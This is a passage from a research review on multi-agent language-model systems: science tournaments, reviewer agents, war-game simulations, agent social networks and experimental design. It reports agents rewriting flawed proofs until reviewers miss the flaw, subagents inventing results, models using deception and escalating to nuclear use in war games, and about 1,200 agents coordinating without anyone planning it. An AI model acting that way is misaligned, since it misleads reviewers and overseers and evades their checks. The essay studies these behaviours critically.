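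## Looking for it in scientific research, strategic planning and open deployments

Coding teams could run tests to see whether their program worked. Science and planning seldom allow such a quick check, so researchers looking there for arms races, division of labour and mutual correction usually lack a reliable score. They also have to work out whether a good result came from agents improving one another's work or from the system searching for longer than one model would have, a question that token budgets also raised for coding teams.

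### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist applies something like the self-play of board games to science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that all run on the language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist sets a research goal. A generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. A reflection agent reviews the hypotheses, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs to decide which is better. It uses a debate of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single step for the weaker ones.

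Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A hypothesis's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. New hypotheses start at 1200, so one rated 1400 should beat a new one about 76% of the time. The rating depends entirely on which hypotheses the ranking agent prefers.

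An evolution agent then combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. It leaves the originals in place, and the new versions have to win their own matches. A meta-review agent summarises recurring points from the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions. The model's parameters don't change, but later hypotheses face stronger rivals and can benefit from criticism of earlier ones. This resembles an autocurriculum, but the designers assigned the roles, so the division of labour isn't emergent.

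Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal parts and compared the best hypotheses from each. On average, across 203 research goals, the ratings of these hypotheses rose throughout the run. If each part produced about the same number of hypotheses, more search alone would not explain the improvement, so the system probably did build on its earlier work. But a single model that kept revising its own best drafts might have done this just as well, and they don't compare the two with equal computing. They do note that two single models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computing.

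### Whether the winning hypotheses are true

Ratings could rise because the hypotheses got better, or only because they got better at winning debates. The second is a real risk because the generation agent receives a summary of past debates, which includes what the ranking agent tends to criticise. To check, Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist answer the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ranking favours correct answers on multiple-choice questions. A new hypothesis about a disease is probably harder to judge, because nobody knew the answer when the model's training text was written.

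In another benchmark, which is more like research, Co-Scientist had to rediscover ideas from 200 biology papers published after the model's training data ended, while a filter kept the answers out of its search results. The researchers measured how often a review would score a correct idea higher than an incorrect one; guessing would achieve 0.5. Ordinary reviews achieved 0.521. Reviews guided by the meta-review agent achieved 0.597, so even the guided reviews would put about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. A tournament that combines many comparisons may do better than a single review.

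The evidence that the agents improve one another's work is also weak. Revision by the evolution agent raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. Web search, which a single agent could also use, made a much clearer difference. The reflection agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

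Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three single models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system wrote each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Ranking the four at random would give each an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

### What the laboratory tests found

Laboratories tested some of Co-Scientist's proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver.

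| Proposals | What the researchers tested | Result in cells or laboratory-grown tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | Five that oncologists picked from the top 30 | Three inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in leukaemia | Three that experts picked from the top of the list | One inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | Seven | Five reinforced each other's effect in one cell line, three in another |
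| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Three that experts picked from the top of the list | Drugs for two of them reduced fibrosis |

The one success without earlier evidence was a compound called KIRA6. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomoles per litre, compared with 180 for the non-cancerous control cells. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose that worked on either of them would have harmed the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

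Co-Scientist was also asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A research group had already found the answer but had not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding.

These successes don't show that the tournament was necessary. The single drugs and the fibrosis targets all came from the top of the rankings, so we can't tell whether lower-ranked ones would have done worse. Experts also chose what to test, which may partly explain the successes. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) rightly claims only that, in the leukaemia work, the system produced candidates that received laboratory support in settings guided by experts.

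### Reviewer agents in mathematics

In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a DeepMind system in which a coordinator agent agrees on goals with a mathematician and then assigns them to parallel workstreams. A workstream can finish its report only when every reviewer agent has approved it. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had solved 19%.

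This comparison doesn't isolate teamwork either. The standard test of Gemini 3.1 Pro limits the number of tokens, whereas the co-mathematician had no such limit, could spend up to 48 hours on a problem, and had different tools. Zheng and colleagues discuss three problems from another test where the system did better than single models. In one, it used a program that solves logical puzzles, and in another, it looked up the exact wording of a theorem. The third was the only one in which reviewer agents found errors that other agents then corrected.

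The clearest example of one agent helping another comes from the mathematician Marc Lackenby's work on an open problem about finite groups. A workstream had settled for a weaker result but changed direction after a reviewer agent noticed a way to prove the full statement. Another review found a gap in the resulting proof, which Lackenby knew how to fill. The reviewers contributed to the proof as well as checking it, but it also needed a human expert.

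Zheng and colleagues also saw two harmful patterns that nobody had designed. In a "false consensus", an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. In a "death spiral", the agents never agree and their reasoning gets worse with each revision. The first pattern resembles one side of an arms race, with the writer adapting faster than the reviewers. It gives the dynamics claim some limited support because the behaviour came from interaction, but Zheng and colleagues call it relatively rare and don't say how often it occurred.

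### Reviews that did not change the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. In each project, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 could delegate work to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing resources for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

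The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost all their technical problems without human help. But they didn't make substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The lead agents had access to a reviewer subagent and to outside AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer subagent never accepted a paper. The lead agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than trying a new approach. As in the coding teams, failure did not retrain the model, so an agent could respond to a rejection by changing the wording. In the false consensus in mathematics, agents also satisfied or answered reviewers without fixing the underlying problem.

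More search alone would probably not have made these projects succeed. Both lead agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the other project with GPT-5.6 Sol, again using several agents. That run used the whole budget in just over two days and failed in many of the same ways.

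The agents were better at catching false reports. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent caught all five. It had been instructed to double-check the subagents' work, so the checking wasn't emergent. The experiments didn't compare the team with one agent working alone, and two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though they criticised basic problems such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

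### Arms races in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play nations named after colours in a war game. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. According to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models escalated at first and were prone to arms races, and none de-escalated during a game. In one example, Orange attacked Purple, and GPT-4, playing Green, responded by seeking an alliance with Blue and expanding its own forces.

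This looks like an arms race, but the models may also have armed because nations in texts about crises usually do. A control could replace the other nations with peaceful, scripted ones. If Green still built up its forces, the cause would be the model's existing tendencies rather than its interaction with other models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions before acting, which let them deceive each other. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes how the models adapted to their opponents. GPT-5.2 was passive at first, and its opponents took advantage by escalating, but it became ruthless when it faced a deadline. Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.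 The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never made concessions.

Accounts differ on how often the models used nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games, while Live Science reports about 75%. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats. A threat is very different from an attack, so quoting the 95% without saying which it refers to could mislead readers.

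The rules of the game may matter more than the choice of model. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a war game in which two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers can't say why their results differed from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and let the players invent their own moves instead of choosing from a list. But the new objective brought the game closer to zero-sum, so the escalation that followed is what one would expect if arms races depend on opposed interests.

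In some war games, a language model acts as the referee and decides what happens after each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the referee's rulings can also escalate the crisis. An experiment on arms races between agents should therefore keep the referee's rules fixed.

### Which real decisions could check a war game

One way to check these results is to compare the models with people playing the same game. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues reported differences between language models and human experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the early rounds but diverged later. They mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about adversaries, in contrast to the deception in Payne's games. This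 difference suggests that a model's behaviour in one war game poorly predicts its behaviour in another. Since the people were also playing a game, even close agreement between them and the models would not show how either would act in a real crisis.

Researchers can compare models' decisions with real ones from history. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that simulates the two world wars with language-model agents. But a model trained on history books may be repeating what it has read about those wars. Decisions made after its training data ends would be a better check. Researchers could give models the public information available at the start of a trade dispute, have them play each government, and compare their moves with what the governments do over the next few months. Models could also play the towns upstream of a city that is planning its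 water supply, and researchers could compare their offers with those in the real negotiations. Simulations of nuclear crises are much harder to check because so few crises have occurred, whereas researchers working on Diplomacy had records of many human games.

These comparisons would show whether models behave like people. Panda and Reddie argue that war games between models provide data on models, not on the human behaviour behind real conflicts. To learn how AI advisers will behave, researchers would need to compare the games with the advice that models give to planners making real decisions. Governments are unlikely to publish records of that advice. Companies that use agents to negotiate with suppliers might be more willing to publish theirs, and they would learn much sooner whether a deal had worked.

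### Whether agents adapt to one another on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, lets researchers observe agents outside an experiment. Agents can post, comment and vote, while people can only watch or operate their own agent. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the agents also work elsewhere, for example as coding agents or personal assistants. The site's homepage listed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is about one post for every two agents, so many of them probably do very little.

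A busy site can also have little real interaction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that many agents may respond to the same popular post without engaging with one another. Better signs of interaction are pairs of agents that repeatedly answer each other and conversations that continue after the first reply.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found some signs that they adapted. Agents posted more after getting many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from their declared personas. Communities developed their own norms, and agents objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, but individual agents usually withdrew from a quarrel instead of escalating it.

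The findings therefore offer little evidence that agents fall into arms races. They don't support spontaneous specialisation either, because agents departed further from their personas the more they interacted. However, Moltbook's agents had no shared project that would have made specialising worthwhile.

It's also unclear how much of the change came from interaction. An agent might post more after a popular post because its topic is in the news, or because the person operating it takes more interest. Agents that run on the same model may write alike because they have read the same thread. Researchers could test the effect of upvotes by adding a few to randomly chosen posts and comparing what the agents did next.

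### What a single incident shows about frequency

In August 2026, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had coordinated in July without anyone planning it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This is strong evidence that unplanned coordination can happen on a large scale outside a game, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

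If this were the only case in 100 comparable deployments, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. The 1,200 agents count as one case because they influenced one another. This estimate requires a count of comparable deployments and assumes that nobody missed a case. People are also more likely to notice an incident that causes trouble than one where agents quietly help each other with their work.

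To estimate the rate of coordination, a company would have to search the records of randomly chosen deployments, including ones where nothing seemed to have gone wrong. It would also need to note whether the agents could communicate and whether they could gain from working together, because a rate from one kind of deployment may not apply to another.

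## Checking whether game scores and game conduct predict real results

The prediction claim should take the fewest resources to test of the four, because nobody has to train a model on games. Researchers only need to measure many models in a game and on the real task, then compare the results. If the results agreed, a company could use a quick game to choose which model to try first on an expensive job. The hard part is showing that the game adds information beyond an ordinary test of ability.

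### Forecasting a strategy game and forecasting the world

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores in a multi-agent game, Freeciv, with their scores at forecasting real events. Freeciv is an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. In the main test, the game's built-in programs control all the civilisations and the language models only watch. A model reads reports from three moments in a game, then answers three kinds of question. It forecasts quantities and events, such as the size of a treasury or the capture of a city. It infers hidden facts, such as which civilisation is the most aggressive. It also predicts what will change if the researchers edit the saved game, for instance by destroying a city. The researchers can check the answers because the game records its hidden state and they can continue it with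 and without the edit.

The researchers combined the results into one score, where 100 is an estimate of the best that anyone could do. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eleven models in the main comparison, with 29.5. The researchers compared the models' scores with results from three projects that rank models on real-world forecasts: ForecastBench (which has two tables), Metaculus FutureEval and Prophet Arena. They measured agreement with the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

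| Compared with the game score | Number of models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament table | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | −0.57 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary table | 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 to 1.00 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.98 |
| An index of general ability | 11 | 0.76 | 0.29 to 0.93 |

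Li, Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these correlations. The intervals in the table come from a standard formula that is only approximate for so few models. When the researchers pooled the four forecasting tables, the correlation was 0.73 with a p-value of 0.009, so the link between the game and real forecasting is probably not due to luck. But they decided which leaderboard entries to include partly after seeing some results, which makes the p-value less reliable.

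According to their abstract, the game score correlates more closely with real forecasting than with general ability. The correlations in the table fit this, but the intervals overlap heavily. Someone who wants to predict forecasting also needs a different comparison, between how well the game score and the general index each predict it. On the same models, the general index did better on three of the four tables, for example by 0.99 to 0.95 on FutureEval. It did worse only on Prophet Arena, where only three models had all the necessary scores.

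The researchers also argue that the game measures something separate from general ability, because scores on the hidden traits barely correlate with the index. This is weak evidence, because in the standard setting models order pairs of civilisations correctly only 50% to 56% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. Scores that are mostly chance would not correlate with the index either.

Even within the game, forecasting skill was a poor guide to how useful a model's advice was. In a smaller experiment, four models advised a language model that was playing Freeciv. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at forecasting quantities and events, yet its advice lowered the player's score by 0.66 points compared with letting the player review its own plan. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but a company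 that chose an adviser by its forecasts alone could have picked the wrong model.

### How much the game adds to general ability

A partial correlation estimates how closely game and task scores agree once general ability has been taken into account. One way to calculate it is to predict each model's game score and task score from its general ability, then correlate the errors. If models that do surprisingly well in the game also do surprisingly well at the task, the game adds information. With g for the game, t for the task and a for general ability, the same result comes from

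r(g,t | a) = [r(g,t) − r(g,a) × r(t,a)] / √[(1 − r(g,a)²)(1 − r(t,a)²)].

Suppose a negotiation game correlates 0.80 with success in a team of coding agents, and general ability correlates 0.85 with that success. Suppose also that the game correlates 0.76 with general ability, as Freeciv did. The partial correlation is then

(0.80 − 0.76 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.85²)] = 0.154 / 0.342 ≈ 0.45.

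The correlation has shrunk from an apparently strong 0.80 to a moderate level. General ability alone would account for 72% of the variation in the models' success with the team, and adding the game would raise this to 78%. That gain might justify running a game that needs few resources, but probably not one that needs many.

The result also depends on how many models the researchers tested. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert the partial correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which is 0.48 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 4), where n is the number of models. With 15 models, the 95% interval for z is 0.48 ± 0.59, which converts back to a partial correlation between about −0.11 and 0.79, so the game could be very informative or no use at all. With 21 models and the same estimate, the interval would just exclude zero.

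*CivWorldBench* reports enough data to do this calculation for the five models on FutureEval. The partial correlation between game and forecasting scores is about 0.36, with an interval from about −0.92 to 0.98, which is too wide to answer the question.

Two further problems make such estimates look better than they are. An index measures general ability imperfectly, so controlling for it still leaves some general ability in the partial correlation. The formula also counts all models equally, although they are often related. Three successive models from one company may share most of their training, and would then provide less evidence than three unrelated ones.

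### Games with only one player

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' results in four video games with their ranks on 20 benchmarks. Results in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, correlated strongly with results on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Candy Crush results also correlated with coding, while results in Tetris and the number game 2048 correlated with puzzle benchmarks.

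All four games are single-player, so the study doesn't test whether competition or cooperation in a game predicts anything. Studies of multiplayer games could use these single-player games as a baseline. If Sokoban scores predict coding ability as well as scores from a game with opponents do, the opponents aren't what makes the second game informative.

The correlations are also shaky, and they appear only in a chart, without uncertainty intervals. Four games and 20 benchmarks make 80 correlations, and about four would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no game were related to any benchmark. Three of the eight models never got a single box onto its square in Sokoban, so they could not be ranked against each other on that game. The table of benchmark ranks also seems to contain errors. It ranks GPT-4o first and o3, a stronger reasoning model, seventh on a set of mathematics problems.

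The study focused mainly on the harness, the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions. In Candy Crush, o3 scored 106 without the harness, slightly below the average for random moves. It scored 647 with a harness that described the board in text and kept a record of earlier moves. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large. A game score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and a forecast based on that score could fail if the same model uses a different harness for real work.

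### The cheap tests a game has to beat

Most models already have scores on ordinary tests, which cost much less to run than a multi-agent game. Two studies seem to disagree about how well these tests predict what agents can do.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found only weak correlations between three common tests and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but their software repair scores spanned 30 points. To address this, Qin and colleagues turned successful agent runs into questions that a model can answer in a single response, by picking an option or completing a text. In one type, the model sees the first steps of a repair and has to choose the next one. They report that these questions predict later performance much better.

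Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got useful predictions of models' scores on four agent benchmarks from carefully chosen questions in existing tests. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 questions from nearly 60,000 across 19 benchmarks, partly by how well the models' answers matched their ranking on that agent benchmark. They then fitted a formula that converts the answers into a predicted score. With so many questions and only 14 models, some questions will match the ranking by luck, so they left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score.

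These predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. A similar method picked the better of two models 84% of the time, and the questions cost well under 1% as much as the full agent benchmarks.

Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Qin and colleagues compared base models' scores with those of later versions that had received further training, which may have differed greatly between developers. They also used overall scores, on which several models were nearly tied. Song and colleagues tested the same models on both sets of tasks and looked for questions that separated them. Even so, their predicted model rankings were least accurate for SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.67 compared with an average of 0.81. Without a resampling step that reduces the effect of noise, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified was only 0.39.

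A question can be a good predictor without resembling the task. Of the 100 questions PACE selected to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 involved understanding images, although the benchmark contains only text. So a board game might predict coding ability even if it has no obvious connection to code. But a developer who proposes a game for this purpose should show that it predicts better than 100 cheap questions, and PACE's results make that a fairly demanding standard.

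Testing teamwork is the most promising way for a game to meet that standard, because all four of PACE's targets test an agent working alone. In the survival game ALEM, GPT-5.4 came second on basic tasks but coordinated less well than a much smaller model. If ordinary tests mostly reflect how well a model works alone, they could miss such a weakness, and a cooperative game might reveal it. Song and colleagues warn that their predictions may be less accurate for models unlike the 14 they used, so any comparison with a game should include new kinds of model.

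### Whether people act outside the laboratory as they do in games

Conduct is harder to predict than ability. A very capable model may keep its promises or break them, and its score on a mathematics test won't show which. Economists have long had a similar argument about people. They measure generosity and trust with simple games, such as giving someone money and letting them decide how much to share with a stranger.

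Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, doubted that behaviour in these games is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. People may act more generously in a laboratory because they know researchers are watching them. The stakes are usually small, the setting is unfamiliar, and the volunteers may differ from the people who make such decisions for a living. Levitt and List cited an experiment in which sports-card dealers repaid generous offers with better cards when they knew they were being studied, but were much less likely to do so in ordinary trade when their reputation wasn't at risk.

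Camerer (2015), in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, replied that laboratory findings had usually held up when researchers deliberately matched the laboratory to the field. He also disputed how clearly the data on card dealers showed a difference.

*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared how people played several games about sharing and trust with how the same people were observed to behave outside the games and how they said they had behaved in the past. Behaviour in the games explained both poorly.

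Camerer's reply and this result can both be right, because a finding may hold in general without identifying which individuals will act on it. A game may correctly show that people give more when watched, even if the person who gives most in the game is not the one who helps most in the street. Evidence of the general effect bears on the dynamics claim, and it is what someone needs to judge whether watched agents will behave better. Choosing between two models requires evidence that each one's conduct in the game predicts its conduct elsewhere.

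Noise may explain part of the weak link between people's conduct in the two settings. One decision in a game is a poor measure of how generous someone usually is, and so is one decision in the field. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that would repeat on another occasion, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the game × reliability in the field).

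If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.3, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.15. Low reliability is easier to fix for language models, because an experimenter can average a hundred runs of the same model in the same situation. Scrutiny may be a bigger problem for models than for people. A model has probably read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and may recognise it as a test, whereas a broken promise in the middle of a coding project doesn't resemble a textbook example.

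### The same comparison with language models

A comparable study of language models could take twenty models and compare how often each betrays a partner in a game with how often it breaks a promise to a partner at work. No such study seems to have appeared. Conduct may not carry over even from one game to another, since models mostly gave cooperative reasons for their choices in one set of war games and used deception in another.

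Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used both simple games and more realistic tasks, but to test a method for improving coordination. After each round, an agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on four traits related to warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four related to competence, such as reliability. It also notes the evidence for each rating and uses these notes to decide what to do next.

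The researchers first tried the method in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two players can each take a small safe reward or try for a larger one that they get only if both try. Qwen3-8B played 50 rounds at a time against scripted opponents. Its total in the stag hunt was 65% below the best possible when it played without the notes and 15% below when it played with them. The notes also reduced its losses in the prisoner's dilemma by 42%.

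They then tested the method on teams of three coding agents and teams of five agents that wrote research proposals. They also tested it in a bargaining task and in Werewolf, a game in which most players try to find the hidden enemies among them. The table gives task scores, averaged over 100 runs, for teams in which the model wrote its own notes.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, without notes | With notes | Qwen3-8B, without notes | With notes |
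|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding as equals | 51.2 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Coding under a planner | 45.8 | 50.7 | 45.8 | 53.0 |
| Research proposals | 69.8 | 68.3 | 62.8 | 70.0 |
| Bargaining | 57.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| Werewolf | 25.3 | 29.5 | 43.3 | 55.8 |

Seven of the ten scores rose, so a method that worked in two very simple games often helped in richer tasks too. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to develop such methods with few resources. But it doesn't show that a model's own conduct in the prisoner's dilemma predicts its conduct in a coding team. The opponents in the simple games cooperated at a fixed rate because the researchers had programmed them to. A study of prediction would have to find out whether a language model's conduct is equally stable.

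The coding results also show why conduct should be measured separately. When Qwen3-8B agents worked as equals, the notes raised their coordination rating from 74.3 to 86.5, but their code score fell slightly. In the pairs that Khatua and colleagues studied, messages likewise reduced conflicts between edits but did not make the combined program work more often. A game could therefore predict which agents will plan and communicate well without predicting which team will write the best software.

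A comparison of two models offers slight evidence of how stable a model's habits are. In most of these tasks, GPT-4o-mini described its partners in vague and favourable terms, while Qwen3-8B made sharper distinctions between them. In coding, both models judged their partners with similar objectivity, probably because error messages leave little doubt about whose work has failed. Two models are far too few to generalise from, but the pattern is plausible. A model's habit of trusting everyone in Werewolf might predict well how it will negotiate but be a poor guide to how it will review code.

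## Designing experiments that could decide the question

To test the skill claim, a company that wants better teams of coding agents could train copies of one model in different ways, with and without games, then compare them on real tasks, alone and in teams. To test the method and dynamics claims, researchers could turn a game into a software project one step at a time and see where the agents stop adapting to one another. To test the prediction claim, they could write down forecasts from game results before anyone runs the real tasks.

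### Four ways to train one model

The skill experiment divides copies of one language model into four groups, or arms.

| Arm | Further training |
|---|---|
| Co-adapting | Games against copies that are also learning |
| Frozen | The same games against saved copies that no longer learn |
| Practice | Tasks for a single agent that a program can check |
| Untrained | None |

The three trained arms need equal budgets, and matching them on both training steps and tokens to learn from is fairer than matching them on number of games. In self-play, the model learns from both sides of each game, whereas against a frozen opponent it learns only from its own side.

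The frozen opponents also need to be chosen carefully, because a model soon has nothing left to learn from a single weak one. Yuan and colleagues' poker model trained against an equilibrium player and then failed at every other game. A better choice is to save the opponents from a finished co-adapting run and present them in the order they appeared. Both arms then face opponents that improve at about the same rate, but only the co-adapting arm's opponents adapt to the learner. A difference in results between the arms would probably be due to that adaptation.

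The practice arm should include single-player games as well as mathematics and coding problems. Liu and colleagues cite ViGaL, a project in which training on single-player visual games improved mathematical reasoning. Without games in the practice arm, researchers couldn't tell whether the co-adapting arm had benefited from its opponents or just from playing games.

The starting model should already follow instructions, so that the arms don't gain much just from learning to present an answer. It also has to solve some of the real tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one set of tools. The 4-billion-parameter models common in the game experiments might solve too few tasks to show any difference between the arms.

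Every model then attempts the same software, research and planning tasks, once alone and once in a team of three copies. None of these tasks appears in training. The instructions assign no roles, and the single agent gets as many tokens as the whole team.

### Why the comparison needs other practice

Psychologists have faced a similar problem when studying whether mental exercises make people better at other things. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combines earlier analyses covering almost 22,000 participants. It distinguishes near transfer, to tasks similar to the exercise, from far transfer, to tasks with little or no relation to it. The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

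| Control groups | Near transfer, from memory training | Far transfer, from all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Active only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The far-transfer programmes included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 55th percentile, but most of it disappeared when the programmes were compared with an active control group, which does some other demanding activity. Other control groups may do nothing or just watch videos. Journals are also more likely to print positive results, which creates publication bias.

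Active controls didn't reduce the effect in every programme. For action video games, the average effect was 0.08 across all control groups and 0.10 with active ones, and it disappeared only after the correction for publication bias. The evidence on chess is limited because only three of the nine samples had an active control group.

These results don't show that language models will fail to transfer what they learn, and models don't have placebo effects in the way people do. But the non-game material that Li and colleagues used produced about nine tenths of the gain on one model. Without the practice arm, an experiment would compare game training only with no training, and could credit the games with what almost any practice would teach.

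### What result would decide the skill claim

Let T be a model's success rate in a team and A its success rate alone. With c for the co-adapting arm and p for the practice arm, the main estimate is

D = (T_c − A_c) − (T_p − A_p).

Suppose the co-adapting arm succeeds on 42% of tasks alone and 50% in a team, while the practice arm succeeds on 43% and 46%. The gains from teamwork are 8 and 3 points, so D is 5 points. This would suggest that the games taught the models something about working together that other practice didn't.

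D can also be positive when game-trained teams score lower than the practice arm's teams. For example, if game training lowered the solo score to 35% and the team score to 45%, the gain from teamwork would be 10 points and D would be 7. A convincing result therefore requires both a positive D and a higher team score than in the practice arm.

The other comparisons help to explain the result. If the frozen arm gains as much from teamwork as the co-adapting arm, playing games helps but co-adaptation adds nothing. If D is close to zero but the co-adapting arm does better than the practice arm both alone and in teams, the games were good practice in general reasoning, which would support the skill claim but not the idea that games teach teamwork.

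A result close to zero is harder to interpret, because the experiment may have been unable to detect an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes some safeguards from an earlier measuring method, including a null test and a positive control. A null test compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A positive control is a condition with a known effect. For this experiment, researchers could train an extra group directly on team tasks like those in the test. If that group gained no more from teamwork than the others, the test would be too insensitive. The researchers should also decide in advance how small D must be to count as no useful effect.

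### How many tasks it takes

Studies of cognitive training have also tended to be too small. Sala and colleagues report that the typical group had about 20 people, whereas reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175. Significant effects found in small studies are usually overestimates.

Suppose one arm succeeds on 40% of tasks and another on 45%. The number of tasks needed in each arm is about

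n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). D combines four success rates instead of two, which roughly doubles its variance. Detecting a D of 5 points therefore takes about 3,000 tasks in each of the four cells (each of the two arms, working alone and in teams).

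These figures assume that every cell gets different tasks. If all the cells get the same tasks, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of tasks for a paired comparison of models A and B as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, and K is the number of attempts at each task. σ² measures how much a model's result on the same task varies between attempts. ω² measures how much the true difference between the two models varies from task to task.

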